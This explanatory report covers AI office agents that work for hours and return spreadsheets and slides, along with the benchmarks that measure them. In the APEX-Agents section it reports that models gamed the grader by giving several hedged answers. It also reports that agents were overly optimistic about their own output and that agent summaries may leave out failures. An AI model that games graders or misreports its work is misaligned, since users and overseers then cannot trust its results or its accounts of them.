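# AI agents that work for hours and return office documents: what they can do, how to supervise them and how to check their work

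## What these products are and what happens during a run

An office agent is an AI product that takes a goal in ordinary language, works towards it over many steps and returns finished office files, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a slide deck. Prominent examples are ChatGPT Work from OpenAI, Claude Cowork from Anthropic and Copilot Cowork from Microsoft. Each relies on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it files, tools and memory and sets its limits. A run is one attempt at one task, from the request to the returned files, which are called the deliverable. A run can last minutes or hours, and the user does not have to watch.

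By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot why marketing costs rose in November gets a few paragraphs, perhaps with a table, and then has to build the workbook themselves. Anthropic's *The Claude Cowork product guide* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that with most AI tools, turning the answer into a deck or a spreadsheet is "still manual".

An assistant inside one application, such as Claude for Excel, is somewhere between the two. It edits the workbook the user has open, usually while the user watches. An office agent can read an export from the accounting system, find the explanation for an odd figure in an email thread, and write the workbook and the slides that summarise it. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, defines office agents by what they produce and notes that a good file depends on structure as well as content: a spreadsheet operation has to act on the right cells,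 and a presentation has to be coherent as a whole.

The harness can change the file even when the model stays the same. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which AI systems build financial spreadsheets, ran Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork, Claude for Excel and Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One task involved a cost of capital that had to be recalculated until it converged. Claude for Excel used Excel's built-in iteration, while the other two products wrote out the repetitions in copied rows, 30 in one workbook and 41 in the other. This is only one task, but it shows why a judgment of the model in one product may not fully apply in another.

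### From ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined two earlier products, Operator, which clicked and typed on websites, and deep research, which read widely on the web and wrote long reports. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a model with its own virtual computer, two browsers and a terminal for running commands. The agent could return editable spreadsheets and slides, but OpenAI labelled the slide function a beta and said the formatting could be rudimentary. Users could upload an existing spreadsheet for it to edit, but not yet a slide deck.

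According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), developers had started to use Claude Code for almost everything besides code, and the company built Cowork on the same foundations for people who do not program. Cowork opened on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Mac users on the Max plan, who gave Claude access to a folder and let it read, edit and create files there. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), scheduled tasks followed on 25 February, general release on 9 April, and web and mobile versions from 7 July. The January version ran in an isolated virtual machine on the user's own computer. Since the July version, Cowork has run on Anthropic's servers and continues working after the user closes the laptop.

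Microsoft made Copilot Cowork generally available in June 2026, and on 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which also grew out of a coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that gathers information across a user's apps and produces sheets, slides, documents and web apps. OpenAI promises that it can keep working for hours. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) notes that when the magazine tried Agent Mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser the year before, automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes.

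### The line-up in December 2026

A question typed into Claude or Microsoft's Copilot can now turn into a run. Anthropic began to merge Claude's chat with Cowork for individual subscribers on 16 September and announced the same for enterprises on 23 October. A conversation starts as a chat and moves into a Cowork session in the cloud when the task needs one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026). The merged version was off by default for existing enterprise customers, and Anthropic planned to make it the default on 16 November. Microsoft has made a similar change. Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026) announced on 17 November the general release of Home, a single starting point for Copilot's Chat and Cowork. In Home, Copilot may recommend moving a request from Chat to Cowork, and the request moves if the user agrees.

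All three makers have also added agents that act without waiting for a request. OpenAI presented its version, Dots, on 29 September. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes Dots as agents inside ChatGPT that retain context and keep working over time. OpenAI also introduced Spaces, a shared place for files, and ChatGPT's own apps for documents, slides and spreadsheets. According to Mesazhi's *OpenAI prezanton ChatGPT Spaces*, a report from an Albanian news site, the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans get Spaces first, and shared presentations that export to PowerPoint and Google Slides are due some weeks later.

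Anthropic followed on 21 October with Claude Duet. Pro and Max subscribers in the United States can join a waitlist for it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026). Duet sends a short brief each morning, watches the connected apps during the day and takes on tasks such as a sales forecast. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* adds that finished financial models and slide decks appear in a section of the app, and that only the user can mark a task as complete. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent manages work across thousands of connected apps* found that the preview had no Microsoft 365 connector yet and that users could not watch the agent's browser or take it over. Dots were also limited in October to subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's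 answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*.

Microsoft's counterpart is Autopilot. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l'agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026) reports that it can watch Teams channels, follow up on emails and carry a project forward without a prompt. It began to reach customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, on 17 November. At the same event, Ignite, Microsoft made Office in Copilot generally available, which lets people build Word, Excel and PowerPoint files without leaving Copilot. Buyers should check the release dates of the other features announced there. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), an independent count, found 215 separate features in the announcements, of which 76 were generally available. Most of those 76 were for Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, not for the Office programs.

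### One run, step by step

OpenAI suggests a month-end budget variance analysis as a good first task, because the user already knows the work. A variance is the gap between a department's planned and actual spending. Suppose marketing had a November budget of $120,000, but the ledger shows it spent $138,000. The finance director wants a workbook showing the gap for each account and three slides on the causes. The run described here follows the steps in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, with details from other products where they help.

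The finance manager types the request, attaches the budget workbook and connects the accounting export, the email account and the team's chat channel. The harness also gives the model the instructions the manager previously wrote for all tasks, any instructions that belong to the selected folder, and Claude's memory of earlier chats, unless the manager switches memory off before the first message. A preference for figures in thousands that the manager stated last spring could therefore affect the workbook even if the request doesn't mention it.

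Next the model writes a plan and, if the job is large, breaks it into subtasks. Here it might match the ledger to the budget, calculate the differences, search the messages for the reasons for them, build the workbook and then draft the slides. The manager can read the plan and correct it, now or later in the run.

The rest of the run is a loop. The model writes a short instruction to use a particular tool, for example to open a file or run a program. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the record of the run. The model reads the record and writes the next instruction. Connectors, which OpenAI calls plugins, fetch mail, chat messages and shared documents. The desktop app provides files from the manager's own disk and has to stay open even though the work happens elsewhere.

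A ledger export can run to thousands of lines. Instead of reading them all, the model can look at the column headings and a few rows, then write a program that matches each line to a budget account and adds up the amounts. This is quick and usually more accurate than reading, but the model may never see a line with a mistyped account code. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment on Anthropic's servers, which keeps faulty code away from the manager's computer. Anthropic notes that the sandbox does not limit what the agent can read or change through the user's connected accounts.

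For larger jobs, the agent can split the work among sub-agents, further copies of a model that each receive a narrow task and report back. One might search the emails for explanations while another builds the workbook. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of this kind of delegation, includes the instructions for a sub-agent that builds office files. They tell it to assume that its tools work and, if one fails, to report the failure and continue. Commercial products may word their instructions differently, but any such division of work adds a reporting step. If a tool fails on one worksheet, the manager learns of it only if the sub-agent reports the failure and the main agent passes the report on.

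The record of the run has to fit into the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Vendors measure it in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, offered a window of a million tokens in beta. Long runs can fill even a window that large. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Anthropic introduced compaction in Claude on 24 November 2025, so that Claude summarizes earlier messages once a chat approaches its limit.

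After compaction, the model continues from the summary. Suppose the manager said at the start that a $4,000 deposit for a trade fair belongs to October. If the summary omits this, the model treats the deposit as a November cost in later steps, and no error message appears. Files in the sandbox partly solve this, because an agent that saved the rule in a notes file can read it again. The makers are still changing this part of the harness. For example, 9to5Mac reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, came with a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context.

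The agent then writes the workbook and the slides, and may check them, for example by rerunning its totals or by turning the slides into images and inspecting them. *MBABench-2.0* records a workbook from Claude Code in which the model had compared debt service, interest and cash with explicit ranges of plausible values. A test like that can catch an arithmetic slip but will miss a misunderstanding that the test is also based on. If the agent has filed software licences under travel, every total will agree with the ledger, but the explanation of the travel budget will be wrong.

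When the run ends, the files appear in the session with a closing message about the work, and the manager can preview and download them. The model writes this message from the record as it stands after any compaction. A manager who wants to know which ledger lines the program dropped will often have to look in the files or the list of steps.

### How agents make office files

Files ending in .xlsx, .docx or .pptx follow a published standard, Office Open XML. Each one is a compressed package of small text files, with one for every worksheet or slide and others for styles, charts and the links between the parts. Any program that writes these parts correctly produces a file that Microsoft's software will open, so it doesn't need Excel or PowerPoint to make one.

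Writing a script to create the file suits agents that descend from coding tools. The script calls a code library, a ready-made set of functions for one file type, such as openpyxl for Excel or python-pptx for PowerPoint. Some harnesses wrap such functions as separate tools. The sub-agent in *MS-Eval*, for example, has separate tools for applying a formula, creating a chart, creating a pivot table and filling a placeholder on a slide. The method is fast and leaves editable files, but openpyxl writes the text of a formula without calculating the result. Excel calculates it when someone opens the workbook. A previewer that shows only stored results may display an empty cell, and the agent cannot see the number unless it runs the file through a program that calculates formulas.

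An agent can also control office software through code, so that the application itself does the calculations. OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work* describes two ways to do this. ChatGPT Work can create and edit native Google Docs, Sheets and Slides through a connected account, and Codex in the desktop app can work on an open Excel workbook through an add-in. The desktop option did not include PowerPoint at launch. OpenAI also warns that Codex may not control Excel directly for every spreadsheet request, so even with the add-in installed, a user cannot assume that Excel made the file.

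With the last method, the agent uses the screen as a person would. It takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, does so, and takes another screenshot. Anthropic added this to Cowork as a preview in March 2026, and OpenAI's desktop app has it too. It works with programs the agent can't operate any other way, but it takes many small steps, and at any of them the agent can click or type in the wrong place. Researchers test this method separately. For example, *PPT-Eval* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that create and edit presentations by operating PowerPoint on screen.

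When Excel opens a workbook without an error message, the parts of the file fit together, but Excel hasn't compared the figures with the ledger. Suppose November's ledger sheet runs to row 412 but the agent's formula adds up rows 2 to 400. The formula is valid and the cell shows a plausible total. If the twelve missing rows come to $9,000, the workbook reports spending of $129,000 and an overspend of 7.5 per cent, when the true figures are $138,000 and 15 per cent. A number typed in where a formula belongs is just as hard to spot until someone changes an input and the total stays the same.

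A PowerPoint chart usually contains a small workbook and a stored copy of the values it draws, and the two may not match. A Word document stores its table of contents as text that doesn't update until a program refreshes it. Files can also look different in different programs. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that slides in ChatGPT's viewer did not always match the exported PowerPoint file, so a user could approve one version and send another. The company still tells users of ChatGPT Work to check content, layout, formulas and charts before they rely on a file.

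### What the makers claim about hours

The makers' announcements refer to two kinds of hours that readers easily confuse. One is how long an agent can keep working, and the other is how long the same work would take a professional. OpenAI is describing the first when it says ChatGPT Work can stay with a project for hours, as is Anthropic when it says Cowork handles long tasks without timeouts. An agent that works for three hours may do far more than three hours' worth of a professional's work, or it may produce nothing usable.

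The other kind is time saved. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work cut month-end close and forecasting from days to hours for its own finance staff, and that its sales staff used it to produce a tailored demonstration within 24 hours, when one normally takes weeks. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work*, a manager at Virgin Atlantic says that a cycle of competitor analysis went from weeks to hours. An executive at Zapier, an automation company, credits the product with revealing "seven figures in potential sales".

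None of these statements comes with an independent audit or a published method. They leave out the number of cases, the average time the older process took, and whether the new figure includes the time people spent writing the brief, checking the files and repairing them. That last omission matters most for the budget variance. If the agent needs forty minutes and the manager needs two hours to trace the figures, the saving is the time the job used to take minus those two hours and the time spent on the brief. The makers also chose the examples themselves, and Zapier's figure refers to sales that might happen.

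In July 2026 OpenAI said that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, that over 1 million of them used it for work other than software development, and that nearly all of OpenAI's own teams used ChatGPT Work and Codex. These figures don't measure how many of the resulting files were correct.

Microsoft now sells a dashboard that shows a company's spending on AI beside the work it produced. Under30CEO's *Copilot for Business Becomes Microsoft's New Office Front Door* reports that, by Microsoft's own account, the dashboard's figure for hours saved is a model's estimate, not a direct measurement. To measure the hours saved, a company has to time a few tasks itself, both with and without AI, and include the time spent checking the work.

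## Which office tasks agents finish to a professional standard

Anthropic's model Fable 5 scores 78.6 per cent on the public tasks of GDPval, a test of office work that OpenAI introduced in 2025, according to Mercor, a company that sells expert-made tasks to AI developers. It scores 15.8 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, and passes 9 per cent of its attempts at the finance tasks of DAYJOB, a test from September 2026. Since the model is the same each time, most of the difference must come from the tasks, the instructions, the marking and the harness.

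These are all benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of marking. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three of them for the research institute Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The table combines their figures with those for two later benchmarks, introduced in *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) and *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A rubric is a list of criteria, written by experts, that a grader checks one by one.

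| Test | Tasks and average time for a person | What the agent receives | Marking | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations; 7 hours | A full brief, usually with one file or none | Experts compare the result with a professional's version | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia; 29 hours | The client's brief and the necessary files | Experts compare the result with the freelancer's version | 15.8% (July 2026) |
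| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, cut to 240 in September; 2 hours | A clear task in a messy file system | An AI model checks a rubric | 82.4% (October 2026) |
| DAYJOB | 50 healthcare tasks, 13.6 hours; 80 finance tasks, 16.6 hours | A request of 50 to 80 words and 20 to 26 files | An AI model checks a rubric | 24.7% and 23.9% (September 2026) |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 100 tasks for a junior office worker; 2.3 hours | A short request and about two files | Computer code awards and deducts points | 17.91 points; people 27.79 (2026) |

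### A full brief and a professional's version to compare

For GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, from the nine industries that contribute most to the United States economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and prepares a quote in Excel for a potential client. It receives the client's request and a price list, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

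Experts then compare the agent's file with one that a professional made for the same task, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the agent's file wins or ties. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range* reported a rate of 13.7 per cent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, of which 14 points were ties. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

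OpenAI's next two major announcements did not update this rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, includes results from GDPval-AA, a variant that ranks models against each other with Elo points, the rating system used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748 points and Fable 5 has 1,760. Brand and Burnham point out that this variant involves no human work, so it can't show how either model compares with a professional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, includes no GDPval figure.

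A win-or-tie rate of 85 per cent means that graders rated the agent's file at least as good as the professional's in 85 per cent of comparisons. The better file may still contain an error, so the rate doesn't mean that a user could send 85 of every 100 files to a client. With the budget variance workbook from the previous section, a grader who does not recalculate the totals might well prefer an agent's version that has clear charts but leaves out twelve ledger lines to a professional's version with the right totals and a plain layout. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI has published little about these comparisons, including whether graders judge as a paying customer would or go by appearance.

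The briefs also spare the agent some of the work of deciding what to do. Those in the public set average 337 words, and three quarters of the tasks come with at most one file. According to Finley and colleagues, OpenAI's paper on GDPval found that GPT-5 did worse when the brief left out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. The GDPval score is therefore useful to a manager who could write such a brief in five minutes. It is less useful when working out what to ask for takes most of an afternoon, because it doesn't measure that step, which is then the hardest part of the job.

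Scores on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public may also be too high, because developers may have trained models on those tasks, deliberately or not. Mercor wrote similar tasks and kept them private. Claude Opus 5 scores 85.6 per cent on the public tasks and 62.9 per cent on the private ones, while Grok 4.6 drops from 86.0 to 61.8 and Fable 5 from 78.6 to 65.3. Harder tasks would lower every score, but they would not obviously move Fable 5 from last to first among the five models listed, which suggests that some models have an advantage on the public tasks. This evidence is weak, though, because Mercor does not explain how it graded the results and has a financial interest in selling private tasks.

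### Freelance projects, mostly multimedia

In the Remote Labor Index, experts also compare the AI's work with a professional's, but the scores are far lower. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total over 6,000 hours of work, worth more than $140,000. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's deliverable at least as good as the freelancer's.

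When the test came out, the best agent finished 2.5 per cent of projects to a professional standard. Opus 4.6, running in Claude Cowork's harness, later reached 4.17 per cent. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 results of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent (38 of the 240 projects) for Fable 5.

Better models account for only part of that rise. For the July results, the researchers allowed up to 24 hours per project, compared with one hour in early runs. They also provided more than 30 professional programs and had a second agent criticise each deliverable until it approved the work or the budget ran out. A subscriber using an office agent may get much less time, software and review, and so a lower rate.

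The scores are low mainly because of the kind of work tested. The researchers selected projects that a judge could assess by looking or listening, so the collection leans towards 3D models, architecture, video and audio. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn in 3D with a different stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the setting of the stone was still crude, and the Center says that none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it shows would pass as finished work. Success rates were no lower on projects that took humans more hours, so the length of the projects does not explain the failures.

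The 15.8 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants a budget workbook. It is more relevant to a marketing team that wants an office agent to produce a product video or a floor plan along with the slides.

### An answer somewhere in the files

The APEX-Agents benchmark is closer to ordinary office conditions. Mercor's experts, professionals with five to ten years at leading firms, built 33 simulated workplaces, which contain over 160 files each on average, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*. The questions are clear, for example whether the data exposed in a particular breach counts as personal data under European law, but the agent has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files from other clients. An AI model checks the answer against a rubric, and the run passes only if the answer meets every criterion.

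*APEX-Agents* (Hsia, Robinson and colleagues, January 2026) reported a top pass rate of 24.0 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 4.6 reached 30 per cent in February, and Mercor later reported 49.6 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In October, Mercor's *APEX newsletter* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4 per cent (±4.3 points), ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5 per cent.

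The October scores can't be compared with February's because Mercor changed the test in between. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that models had learned to hedge. When asked for one valuation, a model would give several, and the grader would accept the answer if one of them was right. Since September, hedged answers have scored zero. Mercor also kept only 80 tasks in each field and rewrote unclear ones so that the files always point to a single answer, which raised scores overall. Some of the rise from 30 to 82 per cent therefore comes from clearer tasks. The rise from 24.0 to 49.6 per cent was on the original tasks, but the grader then still accepted hedged answers.

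In the new version, some of the necessary details are in messages between colleagues. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93 per cent of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in only about 15 per cent, although both did considerably better when they searched. All the models had been told that the files and messages could contain relevant information. So even a strong model may miss a rule that a colleague stated in an email, unless the user mentions the email.

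About nine in ten tasks in the original test ended in a text answer, with no spreadsheet or document to build. Scores also vary by field. A list from early September shows top scores on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* of about 68 per cent in law, 67 in consulting and 56 in investment banking, where much of the work is financial modelling. Mercor didn't say whether these were pass rates or average shares of criteria met, so only the order is informative.

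### A short request, and every criterion required

Opus 5.5 passes 73.5 per cent of runs on APEX-Agents and 23.9 per cent on the finance tasks of DAYJOB. Both tests use an AI grader and pass a run only if it meets the whole rubric, so strict grading alone can't explain the gap. DAYJOB's tasks are much longer, require work products such as credit memos and appeal letters, and start with requests like those a colleague might send. The shortest healthcare request is for a morbidity and mortality conference (M&M), where doctors review cases that went badly: "Please draft a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M."

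Standing instructions tell the agent to infer its role and the expected files from the documents, and not to ask questions. Some of these documents are outdated or irrelevant. In one finance task, a bank's memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25 per cent, but a screenshot of a later chat message from the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25 per cent. An agent that relies on the memo would use the wrong rate, even if the rest of its financial model were correct.

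The experts' rubrics have a median of 47.5 yes-or-no criteria in healthcare and 57.5 in finance. Some criteria cover things that aren't in the request, and others check that the deliverable avoids a particular mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 judges the work by opening the delivered files, recalculating values and giving a verdict with evidence on every criterion. The main result is the strict pass rate, the share of runs whose deliverable meets every criterion.

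Finley and colleagues tested 30 configurations, each a model at a given effort level, and gave each one five attempts at every task. Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rates, with 24.7 per cent in healthcare and 23.9 per cent in finance. GPT-6 Astra followed with 11.6 per cent in healthcare and 21.5 per cent in finance, then Fable 5.1 with 9.6 and 19.8 per cent. The median pass rates were 0.6 per cent in healthcare and 2.5 per cent in finance. Ten of the 30 configurations failed every healthcare attempt.

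The quality of the work therefore depends heavily on which model a product uses. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, free users of ChatGPT Work got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which passes 1.6 per cent of attempts at DAYJOB's healthcare tasks and 1.8 per cent in finance. A colleague's good results on a paid plan are therefore weak evidence of how well the free plan will work.

#### What happens when the pass mark drops

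Opus 5.5 passes more often if a run may miss a few criteria. When Finley and colleagues lower the pass mark to 90 per cent of the rubric, its pass rate is 62.4 per cent in healthcare and 58.3 per cent in finance. When they allow only one missed criterion, the rates are 37.8 and 32.9 per cent.

Long rubrics make this gap almost inevitable. If a model had a 97.5 per cent chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, and the results were independent, its chance of meeting all 57 would be about 24 per cent (0.975^57). Real errors cluster, since one wrong input can make a model miss several criteria at once, but the calculation shows how a model can meet nearly every criterion and still fail about three tasks in four.

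If a finance manager handed over 100 tasks like these, about 24 of the deliverables would meet every criterion in the rubric, another 34 would meet at least 90 per cent of it but not all, and the remaining 42 would meet less than 90 per cent. The deliverables would arrive unlabelled, so the manager would have to check each one to find out which group it belonged to.

Repairs to files in the middle group can range from adding a sentence about a minor control to correcting a recommendation for the wrong financing. DAYJOB weights every criterion equally, so its relaxed scores can't distinguish between these faults. In one task, the agent must decide whether a fund's first reports are ready to send, and the reports overstate a share position by $25.7 million. Finley and colleagues note that an agent could find this error, set too weak a condition for releasing the reports, and still pass at 95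 per cent.

The strict rate is therefore the better guide for a file that will go out unrevised. The 90 per cent mark is more relevant for a draft that an expert will revise, provided the expert looks for the missing tenth.

#### Reasons for caution about DAYJOB

Surge AI, which made DAYJOB, supplies data to AI developers and benefits if their models have visible weaknesses. But outsiders can inspect most of the tasks, because Surge AI has published all the healthcare tasks and 50 of the 80 finance tasks. The people who wrote the tasks estimated how many hours each would take a human. In healthcare, a few very long tasks pull the average above the median, which is between five and ten hours.

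Anthropic made both the judge and the leading model, Opus 5.5. If the judge favours files made the way a Claude model makes them, Opus 5.5's reported lead is too large. Finley and colleagues report no comparison with human graders that would show whether the judge has this bias.

The results also don't include a pass rate for people, which could be 40 per cent or 90. A professional who got a 12-word request and 20 files, and couldn't ask questions, would presumably miss some of 50 criteria too. Users of an office agent can also answer its questions and correct its plan, which the test doesn't allow, so a supervised agent may do better than these scores.

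### How people scored only 27.79

OmegaUse-OfficeVal does include a human score, which is surprisingly low. Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu collected requests from office workers and kept 100 of 1,715 proposals. Each is a job that a manager might give an assistant or intern. The tasks require 115 files, including 48 Word documents, 40 PowerPoint presentations and 24 Excel workbooks, so this test is the closest of the five to what an office agent produces every day.

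Under this marking scheme, a file can score low even if it meets most of the requirements. A program first checks whether someone could open, edit and use the file, and a single failure here means zero for the whole task. It then adds points for each completed requirement and deducts points for damage, such as unwanted changes that the user would have to repair. For example, if a worker earns 12 of 20 points but loses 4 for a chart that now covers some text and 4 for a deleted table, the result is 4 out of 20, or 20 out of 100.

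People averaged 27.79 on this scale. They were junior workers, and their pay scheme rewarded speed as long as the quality was acceptable. At least two people did each task and Zhou and colleagues counted the better submission, yet 29 per cent of these scored zero and only 21 per cent scored above 50. The tasks are difficult, but the scoring is probably also stricter than most managers are, since an employer who found nearly a third of an assistant's best work worthless would be unlikely to keep assigning such tasks.

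The best model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, averaged 17.91, or about 64 per cent of the human figure. This score isn't comparable with DAYJOB's 24.7 per cent, because it is an average of partial marks, while DAYJOB's figure is the share of complete passes.

The other four models were Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M3, all from Chinese companies. Zhou and colleagues tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results don't show how ChatGPT Work or Claude Cowork would compare with the junior workers. Models differ too much on DAYJOB for a reliable guess.

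One of the experiments is relevant to those products. Kimi K2.6 worked in three ways: writing code, operating the programs on screen, or both. It scored 14.41 with code alone, 13.77 with both, and 0.78 with the screen alone. On shorter office tasks from OSWorld, an older test, using both methods scored highest and code alone scored lowest. An agent that has to click through a program seems to be at a serious disadvantage on long jobs that end in a file.

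### What a run costs

At developers' prices, Opus 5.5 costs an average of $7.10 per attempt at a DAYJOB healthcare task and $11.47 per attempt at a finance task. The cheapest configurations cost a few cents per attempt. The most expensive, Fable 5.1, costs more than Opus 5.5 and passes less often. The Remote Labor Index capped costs at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The five models in OmegaUse-OfficeVal cost between $0.22 and $1.76 per task, compared with an estimated market price of $6.86 for a person to do the job.

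The price per token is a poor guide to what a task costs, because models differ in how much work they do on it. On GDPval tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort and 60 for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Subscribers rarely see these costs directly, since their runs draw on a monthly plan's allowance.

Failed runs also cost money. At a strict pass rate of 23.9 per cent, Opus 5.5 needs about four attempts, costing $48 in total, to produce one finance deliverable that meets every criterion. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and takes two hours to check each file, checking those attempts costs about $500. In practice the reviewer would repair a near miss instead of ordering a new run, so the real cost should be lower, but the reviewer's time is still likely to cost far more than the model.

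### Useful drafts, and work that is not ready

The case for rapid progress is strong. The best evidence comes from DAYJOB, which tested older and newer models on the same tasks with the same judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, passes 5.5 per cent of the finance attempts and 1.6 per cent of the healthcare attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, passes 21.5 per cent in finance and 11.6 per cent in healthcare. In the Remote Labor Index, the top rate rose more than sixfold in less than a year, partly because of the better set-up. A model whose work meets 90 per cent of a demanding rubric in most of its runs can also give an expert a useful draft.

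The tests may also understate what agents can do. Brand and Burnham suspect that the original APEX-Agents did, because its harness gave models 79 tools, many of them wrappers around code libraries that the models could probably have used better directly.

But on the DAYJOB tasks even the best model leaves something wrong or missing in three runs out of four. In OpenAI's internal tests, which use unpublished tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 43.2 per cent on management consulting tasks and GPT-6 Astra only 40.9 per cent on data science tasks. The high scores come from tests with clearer questions, and most real office work is messier than any of the five tests. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks they compared leave out a company's policies and strategy, and the conversations needed to find out what a client wants. They conclude that even near-perfect scores would not mean that AI could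 do these jobs from start to finish. They expect people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

Both accounts are consistent with the same results. An agent with one of the leading models is likely to do well on a self-contained task with a full brief. Given a vague request and twenty files, it will probably return a draft with at least one fault that matters to an expert. OpenAI's suggested first task, the month-end budget variance, resembles a GDPval task if the manager attaches the budget and the ledger export and states which deposits belong to which month. It is much closer to DAYJOB if the manager writes "can you see why marketing is over?" and connects a mailbox.

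The table lists the features that seem to affect whether agents finish a task to a professional standard. The evidence is strongest for how detailed the brief is and whether the agent works through code or the screen, because researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. The other rows are less certain because they are based on comparisons between tests or models, or on single cases.

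| Feature of the task | Better odds | Worse odds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Says where the data is and how to approach the problem | One or two sentences | GPT-5 did worse on GDPval with less detail, according to Finley and colleagues |
| Way of working | The agent can build the file with code | The agent has to click through a program | 14.41 against 0.78 points for the same model, in tests by Zhou and colleagues |
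| Input files | One or two, all relevant | Twenty or more, some outdated | GDPval's scores are far higher than DAYJOB's, though the tests also differ in other ways |
| Rules and preferences | In the request itself | In old emails or chats | Some models searched messages in only 15% of runs, as Bennett and colleagues found |
| Premise of the request | Correct | Wrong, and nobody has noticed | Failed cases that Finley and colleagues describe |
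| Type of output | Text, analysis or an ordinary office file | 3D models, video or architectural drawings | At most 15.8% of projects reached the freelancer's standard, according to the Center for AI Safety |
| Use of the result | A draft that an expert will revise | A file that goes out unchanged | In DAYJOB finance, Opus 5.5 meets 90% of criteria in 58.3% of runs and all of them in 23.9% |

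## How length and repetition change the odds

If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting all 100 steps of a task right is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is about 90 per cent. This calculation assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the odds at the next, and that nobody repairs mistakes.

Neither assumption holds in real runs. When a program the agent wrote stops with an error message, the agent can read the message and rewrite the program. If the 99 per cent agent repairs half its mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps with no error left rises from 37 to 61 per cent. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 90 per cent. But agents can more easily repair mistakes that produce a message than mistakes that don't. The Center for AI Safety found that agents working on freelance projects in the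 Remote Labor Index tended to be too optimistic about their output and rarely looked at it critically.

Errors also cluster, as when one wrong input makes a model miss several DAYJOB criteria. For the same average number of errors, clustering leaves more runs with no errors than the simple calculation predicts.

### Time horizons and half-lives

Users rarely know how many steps a job will take or how reliable each step is, so researchers often measure a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR, a research non-profit, uses this measure to define a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent may finish much sooner, because agents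 are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

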